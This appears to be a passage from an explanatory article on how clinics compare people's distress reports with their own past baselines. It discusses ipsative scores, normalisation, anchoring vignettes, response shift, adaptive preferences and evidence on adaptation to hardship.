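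Among people who completed the study, grief improved reliably for 12 of the 66 who reported daily and 11 of the 89 who waited, a difference that could easily be chance. It worsened reliably for two people who reported daily and three who waited. The average grief score in the waiting group fell from 29.7 to 27.4 without any daily reporting. Earlier studies had found that grief eased while people monitored it, but without a comparison group it was unclear whether the monitoring was responsible. The fall in the waiting group also means that a baseline collected soon after a loss may quickly become too high.

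The participants had all sought out an online grief test and agreed to be contacted about research, so they may have been more comfortable with such questions than most people. Two weeks is also much shorter than 50 days. *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight trials with 1,230 participants in total, all of whom had depression or bipolar disorder. In each trial, some participants tracked their moods for at least three months and a comparison group did not. The review found no robust evidence that tracking made symptoms better or worse. None of the trials prompted people several times a day, and some added support, such as a nurse watching for signs of deterioration, which could have offset any harm from tracking.

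An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects in different people. *The user experience of ambulatory assessment and mood monitoring in depression* reviewed 14 studies that collected participants' own accounts. Many participants thought the monitoring was therapeutic, and many reported negative effects. Astill Wright and colleagues note that some people with bipolar disorder find that tracking lowers their mood by reminding them of their illness.

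Asking people the same questions repeatedly can also change their answers without changing their distress. Astill Wright and colleagues raise the possibility that people start giving the same score out of habit even when their mood has changed. This would make their usual range look narrower than it is and could hide a real deterioration. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* reports that people's emotional clarity, or how well they understand what they feel, increased during a study however often they answered. A person's later reports may therefore be more accurate than the early ones in their baseline.

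Asking less often reduces the burden but makes small changes harder to detect, because averages of fewer reports are noisier. A service could normally ask one question a day and offer more frequent prompts for a few weeks when someone expects a risky period, such as coming off medication. People who find the questions upsetting should be able to stop without losing access to help, and the clinic can instead ask them what is usual for them.

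## What is lost when people are compared with each other

Once a clinic has a baseline for each patient, it can rank patients by how far they have moved from it. A nurse with time for only three phone calls would find the ranking useful, but it doesn't show which patients are worse off than others, because each figure compares a person only with their own past.

### What subtraction removes

Felt distress has a lasting part and a part that changes from day to day. A distress report is then

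report today = lasting distress + today's departure + reporting style + noise

Over many days the departures and the noise average out to about zero, which leaves

usual report = lasting distress + reporting style

report today − usual report = today's departure + noise

Comparing a person's reports with their own history removes lasting distress along with reporting style, because both are constant. If Ben usually reports 6 and today reports 5, he could, for example, have lasting distress or just tend to give high numbers.

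| | Lasting distress | Reporting style | Usual report | Report today | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, if he suffers and words it plainly | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Ben, if he suffers less and words it strongly | 3 | +3 | 6 | 5 | −1 |

More reports wouldn't help, because even after a thousand days the clinic would know Ben's usual 6 very precisely but not how to divide it.

Moeller (2015) warns of the same loss in *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies*. If researchers standardise each person's repeated answers, everyone's mean becomes zero, and the means no longer show whether people's experiences differed. These discarded means can be informative. *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* cites a finding that people's average rating across a whole list of values correlated with their well-being, though some researchers subtract that average as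 a mere difference in how people use the rating scale.

A service that responds only to change treats persistent distress as normal. Suppose it phones anyone whose report is at least 2 points above their usual one. Ben could report 6 every day for ten years without getting a call. If he got worse and reported 7, his rise of 1 point would still rank below Ada's rise from her usual 2 to 4. If treatment brought him down to 3 for long enough to reset his baseline, a relapse to 6 would count as a rise of 3, and he would get a call for the same score that hadn't prompted one before.

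### Ipsative scores

Psychologists call a score ipsative if it relates a person's answer to their other answers. The usual kind compares several traits on one occasion, for example by subtracting a person's average across all traits from their sociability score. A personal baseline applies the same subtraction to one question asked on many occasions, so the long-standing warning about ipsative scores applies to it too.

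Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, used ten fictitious graduate students to illustrate the problem. On a qualifying exam, one student scored 600 and another 500, or 58 and 50 after standardising. Clemans then added a constant to each student's four standardised scores so that they summed to 100. The stronger candidate's exam score became 23.5 and the weaker candidate's became 29.2. The order reversed because the stronger candidate had scored even higher on two other measures than on the exam, while the weaker one had scored lower on them. The fourth measure, stage of education, was the same for all ten students, but after the adjustment it varied more than any other because it now reflected how each student had done on everything else.

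Clemans concluded that someone with a low ipsative score may have more of a trait than someone with a much higher one. Hontangas, in *Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests*, repeats the standard advice that such scores are suitable for comparing a person's own traits, as in counselling, but not for choosing between job applicants. Hontangas adds that some researchers have found ipsative and ordinary scores to be correlated, so ranking people by ipsative scores may still be of some use. But the ranking can be badly wrong about any two people, which makes it risky to use when choosing between two patients.

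Researchers still disagree about whether to subtract each person's mean from their scores. *On being better than average in values* notes that this has been recommended as a correction for response style and criticised because the result shows only relative importance. The study's analyses with and without the subtraction gave largely consistent results. A clinic can likewise record both Ben's usual report and the change from it, as "6, −1", so that readers see that the 6 needs an explanation.

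### Dividing by a person's own spread

Researchers often then divide the difference by the person's own standard deviation. *Repeated Exposure to Illusory Sense of Body Ownership and Agency*, an experiment with virtual bodies, calls this "quite common". The division corrects for people who use only part of the scale, but it also puts the result in units of how much the person's felt distress varies. Anyone who compares two people's results therefore assumes that one standard deviation is the same amount of distress for both.

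In an invented example, Dana has a sheltered life, Emil lives where shootings are common, and both report exactly what they feel on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Usual distress | SD | What happens | Distress afterwards | Change | Change in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 3 | A holiday falls through | 16 | +6 | +2 |
| Emil | 40 | 20 | Someone kills his brother | 80 | +40 | +2 |

Emil's distress rose nearly seven times as much as Dana's, but their standardised scores are equal. If Dana had reported 17, she would have ranked above him.

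Suppose instead that Dana's distress swings as widely as Emil's, but she marks only small numbers. She would give the same reports, and the tie would be correct. We can't distinguish these cases from the two series of numbers alone. Clemans quotes the statistician Godfrey Thomson, who called equating standard deviations "in a sense a confession of ignorance". Clemans also showed that no later transformation can repair ipsative scores built from measures with unequal spreads, so a clinic that standardises should keep the original reports.

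Moeller recommends a gentler conversion when the aim is only to put different questionnaires on one scale:

percent of maximum possible = 100 × (report − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option)

A 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 becomes 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The conversion preserves differences between people in level and spread, but it doesn't correct for differences in how they report distress.

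### Equal ranges or equal variances

Philosophers and economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. Utility is a number that represents a person's preferences, and its unit is arbitrary for each person, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether Alice prefers coffee to tea more strongly than Bob prefers beer to vodka.

One proposed solution is range normalisation, also called the zero-one rule. It assigns 0 to each person's least preferred outcome and 1 to their most preferred, then compares positions in between. A nurse using a pain scale that ends at "worst pain imaginable" does something similar if she assumes everyone's worst imaginable pain is equally bad.

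Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argued that this rule follows if well-being is only the satisfaction of preferences and people's preferences fit a bounded scale. Two people at the bottom of their rankings have no preferences satisfied, and the theory has no other respect in which one could be worse off. Hausman saw the rule's implausible results as a reason to reject the theory. For example, the rule counts people who are good at imagining misery as better off, because their actual lives sit further from the bottom of their scale.

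Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, gives an example closer to distress. John has the life he would choose over any other, yet he is depressed. Someone else also has their first choice and is happy. Under the zero-one rule, the two are equally well off and John's depression is irrelevant, so a service concerned with distress can't use the rule.

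In a reply to Hausman, Weintraub (1996) argued that his case for the zero-one rule fails, so a preference theorist may not have to accept it. She also argued that if giving unacceptable comparisons between people is enough to refute a theory of well-being, other plausible theories would be refuted too. Neither argument makes the assumption of equal ranges a better guide to who is suffering more.

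Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, also reject making ranges equal but defend making variances equal. They write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, though they think their arguments are relevant to comparing people. They look for a method that gives each theory "equal say" when the person finds each equally likely.

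One objection to range normalisation is that it uses only each view's two extremes. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a view that absolutely forbids lying. Giving both views the same range makes a lie as bad on the second view as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie therefore mustn't lie to a murderer to save her family, although she is almost certain that she should.

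Their case for equal variances starts from geometry. A person's ratings of n options form a point in n-dimensional space. Someone who rates every option the same has no influence on the choice, and all such ratings lie on one line, so the distance from that line can measure influence. For two options rated 3 and 4, the nearest point on the line is (3.5, 3.5), and the distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. This is √2 times the ratings' standard deviation of 0.5. In general the distance is √n times the standard deviation, so people have equal influence when their ratings have equal standard deviations.

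The result depends on the measure of distance. If distance means the largest gap on any single option, the same argument supports equal ranges. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord acknowledge that ordinary distance isn't obviously the right measure. They add an argument from voting theory, in which equal variances give each theory the same expected benefit from a little extra weight.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's method amounts to comparing standardised deviations, but the version they prefer doesn't justify the tie between Dana and Emil. In that version, the spread covers all the situations a person could face, so that some situations can have higher stakes than others. If Dana's spread included how she would feel if her own brother were killed, her distress over a cancelled holiday would be tiny relative to it. The three concede that this version is hard to apply, and no clinic could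 collect the data for it, because a clinic can calculate the spread only from days the person has lived through.

Giving everyone an equal say is a better aim when people vote than when a hospital decides whom to treat first. When a group chooses a restaurant, it may be fair to stop the person with the strongest feelings from deciding every time. An emergency department that evened out its patients' reports in the same way would move its most distressed patient down the queue. The article compares ways of normalising and doesn't argue that normalising is better than other approaches.

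### Risk status and risk state

Anyone who shares out limited help needs to compare both people's levels of distress and changes in it. Sevilla points out that utilitarians favour the people whose well-being they can improve most, while other theories give priority to people who are badly off. The improvement that help would bring is different from the change since last month. For example, Ada's three-point rise may pass without help, while Ben's lasting distress may respond well to treatment.

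Some specialists in suicide prevention deal with this by recording two comparisons for each patient. Trainee psychiatrists usually learn to end an assessment by calling the risk low, moderate or high. Pisani, Murrie and Silverman (2015), in *Reformulating Suicide Risk Formulation*, object that these labels predict poorly and that "high" could mean either higher than in the general population or more likely than not. Hawton, Lascelles and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of suicide risk in mental health practice*, likewise write that studies have repeatedly shown traditional prediction measures ineffective.

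Pisani and colleagues replace the label with four judgements. Risk status is the patient's risk compared with a stated population. Risk state is the patient's risk compared with their own baseline or another chosen time. The clinician also lists the help immediately available to the patient and the events that could quickly change the risk.

Their teaching case is Mr Colban, a 54-year-old man whose doctor refers him after a routine questionnaire. He answered that nearly every day he thinks he would be better off dead, but in the interview he denies any thought of suicide. The psychiatrists judge his risk status to be higher than the general population's, similar to that of depressed outpatients, and lower than that of patients they usually admit. His risk state is higher than before he discovered his wife's affair six months earlier, but no higher than in the months since. The only new event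 is that the questionnaire detected the problem.

If the psychiatrists had compared Mr Colban only with his last few months, they would have seen no change. They avoided this mistake by comparing him with two periods and naming both. They also made a return to his earlier baseline a goal of therapy. That goal makes sense for Mr Colban, who had a better period to return to, but it would be a poor one for Ben.

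Reporting style affects risk status less than it affects a distress score, because risk status also draws on facts such as diagnoses and previous suicide attempts. But risk status depends on the comparison group. Pisani and colleagues note that someone at high risk by the standards of a college counselling centre might be at low risk by those of a psychiatric hospital. They believe that naming the group helps clinicians agree, but say that researchers still need to test this. *Prevention-Oriented Suicide Risk Assessment*, from the Suicide Prevention Resource Center in the United States, also says that much work remains to validate such models. For now, the case for recording both comparisons rests on each containing information the other lacks, rather than on trial evidence that recording both saves lives.

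### Estimating reporting style directly

A clinic that records Ben's usual 6 still doesn't know how much of it reflects his rating style and how much reflects lasting distress. To separate the two, it needs a standard outside his own reports. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to one such method, mentions that researchers can sometimes check people's health ratings against medical tests. No such test exists for distress, so researchers ask people to rate something that is the same for everyone.

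*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) used anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people. Respondents rate these people on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Since everyone rates the same descriptions, differences in the vignette ratings should show how people differ in using the scale.

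Suppose a vignette describes Rosa, who lies awake worrying most nights and has stopped seeing her friends. Ada and Ben both rate their own distress today as 5.

| | Rating of Rosa | Own report | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4 | 5 | More distressed than Rosa |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | Less distressed than Rosa |

Ada ranks above Ben in distress when each is compared with the vignette, although their reports are equal. With several vignettes of increasing severity, the clinic could place each person more precisely. The method can also detect lasting distress. If Ben had rated Rosa's distress 4, his usual 6 would have placed him above her every year, even if his reports never changed.

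One of the method's two assumptions is that everyone pictures Rosa's distress as equally severe, which critics consider highly questionable. A woman who has lived through a war may imagine milder worries for Rosa than a student would. The fictional doctor's visit that Lewis and colleagues used has the same weakness, since respondents in different countries may have filled in the missing details differently.

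The other assumption is that people judge themselves by the standard they apply to Rosa. This may be false for the people whose reports most need correcting. A mother who fears being judged could rate Rosa's distress a 7 and her own equal distress a 3. Her rating of Rosa looks ordinary, so the method would leave her 3 uncorrected.

Benjamin and colleagues avoided fictional people in some of their calibration questions, such as the one about the darkness of a circle. To see how a correction works, suppose most people rate two circles at 20 and 80, and one woman rates them at 30 and 60. The common gap of 60 points has become 30, so she uses half as much of the scale:

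her answer = 20 + 0.5 × common answer

common answer = (her answer − 20) / 0.5

If she reports distress of 50, the correction turns it into 60. It does the same every day she reports 50, so her lasting distress still shows in the corrected scores. But dividing by 0.5 also doubles the noise, so an error of 4 points becomes 8. The clinic would also have to repeat the questions, because people's tendency to answer high or low can change within weeks.

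The correction assumes that she rates distress the way she rates circles. People have no reason to play down the darkness of a circle, so these calibration questions can detect a general habit of choosing low numbers but may miss reticence about oneself. The adjustment by Benjamin and colleagues changed some of their results. This shows that how people use the scale matters, but it does not show that the adjusted scores are closer to what people felt.

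*Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* cites advice by He and van de Vijver against correcting scores for response styles at all. Moeller explains that such corrections are hard to trust because people who say they are interested in everything may have a habit of agreeing or may really have wide interests. Similarly, someone who marks every symptom as severe may be exaggerating or may have all the symptoms. Moeller suggests including statements that contradict each other. A person who agrees both that they slept well and that they slept badly is probably agreeing out of habit.

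Another approach uses people's memories to check whether their use of the scale has changed. Kaiser's *Using Memories to Assess the Intrapersonal Comparability of Wellbeing Reports* applied it to life satisfaction in a British survey that followed the same people over time. Unemployment and widowhood affected how people used the scale particularly strongly, but the shifts were generally too small to change the direction or statistical significance of the survey's results. This supports comparing people with their own past in research on averages, though clinicians should be more careful when comparing a recently widowed patient's reports with earlier ones.

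Given these doubts, a clinic would do better to use vignettes for deciding which patients to question further than for adjusting anyone's score. If a patient rates Rosa's distress as 1, the nurse has a good reason to ask the patient more about their own distress, which they rated 2.

### When change earns attention

If a service helps people whose reported distress has risen, they can improve their chance of getting help by exaggerating their distress now or by having understated it earlier. Lowering their usual report by one point increases the measured rise as much as raising today's report by one point. Understatement is also harder to notice, because a service has little reason to check on people who say they are well.

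Athletes can manipulate their baseline in concussion testing to hide a later decline. Suppose a player who would normally score 100 on a pre-season memory test deliberately scores 85, then scores 88 after a blow to the head. The doctor sees a gain of 3 points instead of a loss of 12, and may let the player return to the field. Similarly, a patient who fears losing custody of a child could exaggerate their distress in early reports so that a later rise looks small.

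Dividing by the standard deviation also lets people make a later rise count for more by keeping their earlier answers steady. But the service can't treat steady answers as a sign of cheating, because people who have learned to report little may give them honestly.

An adaptive baseline limits how long someone can get more attention by exaggerating. Suppose the baseline is the mean of the last 50 days, and someone starts overstating their distress by 10 points every day. After 25 days the baseline has risen by 5 points, which halves the advantage, and after 50 days the advantage is gone. An honest person whose distress rises and stays high loses attention in the same way, and may learn that they have to report something worse to get it back.

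A person who understates their distress gives up any help they could have had at the time. Many patients also won't know how the service calculates a baseline. Both facts should discourage deliberate manipulation, but they have less effect on someone with a strong reason to hide a change, such as an athlete who wants to keep playing.

Forced-choice questions make exaggeration harder. Someone might have to say whether poor sleep or loneliness troubles them more, so they can't mark both as severe. Clemans cites evidence that such questionnaires are harder to fake than direct ratings, and describes a comparison in which a forced-choice questionnaire predicted eight of ten outcomes better than direct ratings of the same traits. But the format limits exaggeration by leaving out how severe each problem is, so a person who is desperately lonely and hardly sleeps may give the same answer as someone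 with a mild form of both problems.

A service can reduce the reward for a false baseline by giving some weight to the usual report:

priority = a × usual report + b × change

If a person lowers their usual report by one point, they lose a and gain b, so understatement helps them only when b is larger than a. When a and b are equal, understatement has no effect because the formula reduces to a multiple of today's report. But the personal baseline then has no effect either, so reporting style affects the ranking as much as it would if the service had no history.

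## How long deprivation moves the baseline itself

A service can look at both a person's usual report and the change from it, but both depend on the person's past. If that past includes years of poverty, pain or poor sleep, it may be a bad guide to how the person would feel in decent conditions. This can happen in three ways.

| | What happens | Why a personal baseline misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow worsening | Reports rise a little every day | An adaptive baseline rises with them |
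| Return to normal | Conditions stay bad, but reports go back to their old level | The change from the baseline is zero again |
| Late record | Conditions were already bad when the record began | The record has no better period for comparison |

### Slow worsening

Suppose someone's distress rises by 0.01 points a day on a 0–10 scale, and their clinic compares each report with the mean of the previous 30 days. Those days are between 1 and 30 days old, or 15.5 days old on average, so

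gap = daily rise × average age of the baseline days = 0.01 × 15.5 = 0.155

The gap reaches about 0.16 points after a month and stays there for as long as the rise continues. After a year, the person's distress has risen by 3.65 points, perhaps from 2 to 5.65, but the clinic still sees somebody only 0.16 points above their usual state. Using the mean of the previous 365 days as the baseline would widen the gap to 1.83 points, which is still only half of the real rise.

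Smoothing hides even more of the rise, because the smoothed series also lags behind the latest reports. If the person's reports have a standard deviation of 1, the control limit with λ = 0.10 and L = 2.40 is 0.55 points above the baseline. Ignoring noise, the reports would have to rise by about 0.08 points a day to cross that limit with a rolling 30-day baseline, which would take someone from 2 to 10 in a hundred days. With a fixed baseline, even the slow rise of 0.01 points a day would cross the limit in about nine weeks.

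The person in this example reports their distress accurately every day, so a service that keeps the old reports can find the evidence of a decline.

### When reports return to normal

A fixed baseline doesn't help if a person's reports return to their old level. Suppose a man rates his distress at 2 before a spinal injury, 7 in the month after it, and 2 again three years later. He still can't walk, but his change from the baseline is zero. His rating could have fallen for several reasons.

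| Cause | What his 2 means now |
|---|---|
| Feeling less | He feels about as he did before the injury |
| Recalibration | He feels worse than he did, but now saves high numbers for worse things |
| Changed priorities | The things he lost count for less when he judges how he is |
| Expecting less | He judges his life by a lower standard than before |

These causes can occur together. Someone who expects less may feel less disappointed and so less distressed, or may feel the same distress but describe it more mildly.

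Recalibration is a change in what a person means by a given point on the scale, which makes it a change in reporting style. When this happens, subtracting an old report from a new one no longer removes the effect of style, and the clinic can't tell how much of the difference comes from felt distress.

Health researchers study these problems as response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it as an effect that occurs when a change in people's answers goes beyond the change in what the questionnaire is meant to measure. By this definition, a real fall in distress is not a response shift in a distress score. Others have used the term more loosely. According to a US National Academies report on measuring well-being, Ubel and colleagues wanted to drop the term because it covered both real changes in well-being and changes in how people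 use a scale.

The same report gives their example of a woman with chronic pain. She usually rates it 7 out of 10, until she has kidney stones, which hurt far more. Afterwards she rates the chronic pain 5, although it hasn't changed. A clinic that compared this rating with her earlier ones would record a two-point improvement. If the chronic pain then became two points worse, she might report 7 again, and the clinic would think she had returned to her usual state. The National Academies report adds that the kidney stones may also have helped her cope. Her pain score would then be inaccurate, but she really would be less distressed by the pain. Asking about her pain and her quality of life separately might show the difference.

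Changed priorities mostly affect answers to general questions. Suppose a man judges his life by his work, which he has rated 2 out of 10 since a car crash, and his family, which he rates 8. If the two count equally, his rating for his life as a whole is 5. If his family comes to count for 80% and his work for 20%, the rating rises to 6.8, though neither part has improved. A clinic that asked about each part separately would still see the 2 for work.

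Interviews with patients show such changes. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) brought together 14 interview studies. In one, 15 of 28 stem cell transplant recipients (54%) said they had changed what they counted as a good quality of life. Some called theirs good "for their age", or good considering what they had been through. In another, men treated for prostate cancer readily described urinary, bowel and sexual problems when asked, but left them out when they rated their general health because they didn't think of them as health problems.

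All 14 studies found signs of response shift, but not in every patient. In a study of stroke patients, 13 of 46 interviews (28%) showed it. Ten of the studies also mentioned other possible explanations, such as poor memory or difficulty putting feelings into words.

Reports can also rise because people learn to recognise a problem. According to *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology*, psychiatric patients may see their symptoms differently once they recover or learn about their illness. Someone who learns that exhaustion can be part of depression may start to report it, so their score gets worse even though they feel the same.

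### Measuring the shift

The usual way to measure recalibration is the then-test. George Howard and colleagues proposed it in 1979 after evaluating a course designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before, yet in interviews they described it as beneficial. Howard's explanation was that they had come to judge dogmatism by a different standard. The then-test asks people, after a treatment, to rate their earlier state again:

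recalibration = new rating of the earlier state − original rating

adjusted change = rating now − new rating of the earlier state

*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* illustrates this with a patient called Bill. He rated his pain 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards, an apparent improvement of 3 points. Looking back, he thinks he should have rated the earlier pain 6. His recalibration is therefore −2, and the adjusted improvement is only 1 point.

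The adjustment relies on Bill's memory. His pain may really have been an 8 that he now remembers as milder. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory that people infer their past state from their present state and how much they think they have changed. If the theory is right, a patient who expects treatment to have worked will remember the past as worse than it was. On a then-test, this can look like recalibration.

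Most studies find some response shift, partly because each study examines many effects. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* found it in 130 of 150 studies, but in only 793 of the 4,868 effects they examined (16.3%). The effects are often small. In *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes*, Ilie, Bradfield and colleagues (2019) reviewed 35 studies of cancer patients, of which 34 found response shift. Of the 17 that gave effect sizes, 12 reported negligible or small effects, four reported medium ones, and one reported a large effect, on fatigue.

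Small shifts can still change a conclusion. Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, found 89 studies with enough information to compare results before and after adjusting for response shift. The adjustment changed the statistical significance or size of a result, or a decision based on it, in 61 of these studies and for 207 of 502 results. In a study of adolescents, a small adjustment turned an apparent decline in mood into an improvement. Only 8% of studies gave evidence that response shift changed a decision, such as whether a treatment works, but few had looked for it.

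Group averages also hide shifts in individual patients' baselines. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* used then-tests, in which patients re-rate their earlier state, one and two years after knee ligament surgery. Three-quarters of patients had recalibrated by at least 10 points out of 100 on at least one questionnaire, but some had moved up and others down, so the shifts partly cancelled out in the average. The three-quarters figure is probably too high, because patients had more than one chance to reach 10 points and may have misremembered their earlier state. But even half that share would be a serious problem for a clinic that compares each patient with a report from two years ago.

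This research concerns illness and treatment, usually over months. The follow-ups in the cancer review by Ilie and colleagues lasted between six days and two years, so they can't show how much someone's use of a scale changes over twenty years of poverty.

### Hardship older than the record

Carla may have nothing to recalibrate from, because she may never have known anything better. Philosophers discuss cases like hers as adaptive preferences, which form through "the unconscious altering of our preferences in light of the options we have available", according to a definition quoted by Vanier and colleagues.

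Jon Elster made the idea well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasted the fox, who changes his mind without choosing to or noticing, with a person who deliberately trains themselves to want what they can get. He was criticizing utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If people stop wanting what they can't have, a very unequal society could score well.

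Sen applied a similar argument to lasting poverty. People who have no hope of a better life may take pleasure in small mercies and train themselves to want little, because constant grief would make it harder to carry on. Their happiness or satisfied desires are then a poor measure of how deprived they are. Sen concluded that a society should also look at what people can do and be, such as whether they can eat enough or escape preventable disease.

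In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes meeting severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government education programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about these conditions and had not thought of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards, they protested and asked the local government for clean water, electricity and a visiting health worker. A service that compared their complaints with their own past would have concluded that the programme had made them worse off.

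Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the worst of the Bengal famine. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) describes it as India's first public health survey. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with about one in forty widows. Almost all the gap came from the answer "indifferent", which depends more on the respondent's own judgement than "ill" does. Widows were often worse fed and had less access to care than widowers, so Sen took their answers as a sign of how little they expected.

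The survey can't show which of the four causes was responsible. The widows may have felt less distress, or set a lower standard for good health, or felt ill but thought it improper to tell an official. Nobody had asked them the same question before the famine or before their husbands died. The figures also cover only one area, just after a catastrophe.

Later national data look different. Agrawal and Keshri (2014), in *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India*, used a 2004 survey in which illness was 13% more common among older widows than among older widowers, but the widows were much less likely to seek treatment. By then, at least, widows were telling interviewers that they were ill. Low expectations may have kept them from seeking treatment, but they may also have lacked money or someone to take them.

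Few studies have tested Sen's view on individuals' answers. *Morbidity in India since 1944* found only one published test for India, in which Subramanian and colleagues showed that people without schooling reported more illness than the most educated. Like the 2004 survey, that result counts against Sen's view, but some people, like the women Nussbaum met, may still report much less than they would if they knew their conditions could be better.

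### Sleepiness and performance

Unlike most studies of poverty, sleep experiments have an independent measure of harm to compare with people's reports, because researchers can test attention and memory every day. In one experiment, researchers in David Dinges's sleep group randomly assigned healthy adults aged 21 to 38 to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks. In a second experiment, other participants went three nights without sleep. The two experiments involved 48 people in total.

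Participants who spent four or six hours in bed each night kept getting worse at every task over the two weeks. Their ratings of their sleepiness rose quickly at the start but only slightly after that, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. By the end, people on six hours or less performed as badly as people who had missed up to two whole nights of sleep, yet they seemed largely unaware of how much they had declined.

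*Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes* found a similar pattern in young men over a week of short sleep. Their average sleepiness score rose from 3.22 beforehand to 4.66 on day 4, but only to 4.73 by day 7. Performance can deteriorate faster as sleep restriction continues. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, lapses of attention among people on five hours a night increased about 2.7 times as fast in the second week as in the first. Among people on 6.5 hours, they increased at about the same rate in both weeks.

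An app that compared each day's sleepiness with the previous week's would flag the first few short nights and then stop. A fixed baseline would keep showing that the person was sleepier than normal, but not that their performance was still falling.

Felt sleepiness doesn't always level off. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* compares several experiments. Most found a jump after the first short night followed by a modest rise, but in one, sleepiness built up strongly from the second night on. Sleepiness is also different from distress, and two weeks in a laboratory is very different from years of hardship. Still, the participants' ratings levelled off even though they had no obvious reason to hide how sleepy they felt, so a flat series of reports is weak evidence that a harm has stopped growing.

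### Poverty, disability and better housing

The evidence shows that people often don't get used to hardship, so a service can still learn something from a low distress report by someone in bad conditions. The economists Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi used a survey that followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. They found that life satisfaction fell when people became poor, and fell further for those in deeper poverty. It showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor, whatever had made them poor.

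For people like those in the German survey, a fixed baseline from before they became poor would keep showing the loss. An adaptive baseline would stop showing it within weeks or months, even though the people had not adapted. The finding is less informative about Carla, because it depends on answers given before a period of poverty. Poverty in Germany is also milder than the hardship that Sen and Nussbaum describe, and life satisfaction is only loosely related to distress on a given day.

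Results for disability and illness vary. The National Academies report describes an Australian survey that followed people over many years. Those who became disabled had fewer positive feelings and more negative ones, with very little adaptation. But when researchers recorded the moods of dialysis patients and healthy people from moment to moment for a week, they found only small differences between the groups. The studies covered different conditions, and only the Australian survey compared people with their own past. The dialysis study compared patients with other people, so it can't show how the patients felt before their kidneys failed.

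People's negative and positive feelings can also adapt to different degrees. According to the National Academies report, negative feelings rise sharply after the death of a spouse or child and then return to their earlier level, but positive feelings recover only partly. A service that asked bereaved people only about distress would record a full recovery. The same report says that the effects of unemployment and chronic pain seem to last longer than those of marriage. It concludes that adaptation varies by event, so a clinic can't correct for it by adding a standard amount to everyone's report.

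People get used to improvements as well. The charity TECHO gave simple prefabricated houses to randomly chosen families in slums in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga found that the families' satisfaction with life rose substantially, but an average of about eight months later, 60% of the gain had disappeared. The families still had the houses, so the fading gain doesn't mean the houses had stopped being useful. Someone who judged the programme by the later answers alone would undervalue it.

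Together, the German and Latin American results might suggest that people adapt more easily to gains than to losses. But the studies differ in country, method and how poor the people were, so the evidence is inconclusive.

### When people with disabilities say they live well

All this could encourage clinicians to disbelieve anyone who seems content in circumstances they themselves would hate. People with disabilities have the most experience of this. Ilie and colleagues describe the "disability paradox", a term Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger introduced in 1999, as the finding that people with disabilities report a much better quality of life than others expect. This is a paradox only if those expectations are right. Someone who imagines life in a wheelchair may think about what they could no longer do and forget the friends, work and interests they would still have. The National Academies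 report cites a study showing that people underestimate how much they would adapt.

If people with disabilities had merely recalibrated, using the rating scale differently than before, their high ratings would be misleading. Loewenstein, Smith and colleagues tested this by asking people with and without lung disease or diabetes to evaluate the quality of life of someone with the disease. Using a new method to check for recalibration, they ruled it out as an explanation for patients' favourable answers. Their result doesn't cover every condition, but it means a clinician can't assume that a contented patient is using the numbers differently.

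Ubel and colleagues describe how a real recovery can happen. A man with paraplegia gradually stops thinking about jogging and takes up wheelchair basketball. He spends more of his time in a good mood, though his physical abilities haven't changed. His lower distress report is accurate, so a clinician who adjusted it upward would introduce an error.

A person who accurately reports low distress may still want things to change. The National Academies report cites evidence that people would pay large sums or make other major sacrifices to regain functions they have lost. Loewenstein and Ubel argue that a government that looked only at moods would treat an increase in paraplegia as no loss. Paul Dolan and Daniel Kahneman argue that health services should generally give priority to conditions that people don't adapt to. That priority is reasonable when two patients compete for the same treatment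 to relieve suffering, but as a general rule it would penalise people for coping well. The National Academies report points out that people also adapt to poverty, crime and poor schooling, which remain important problems.

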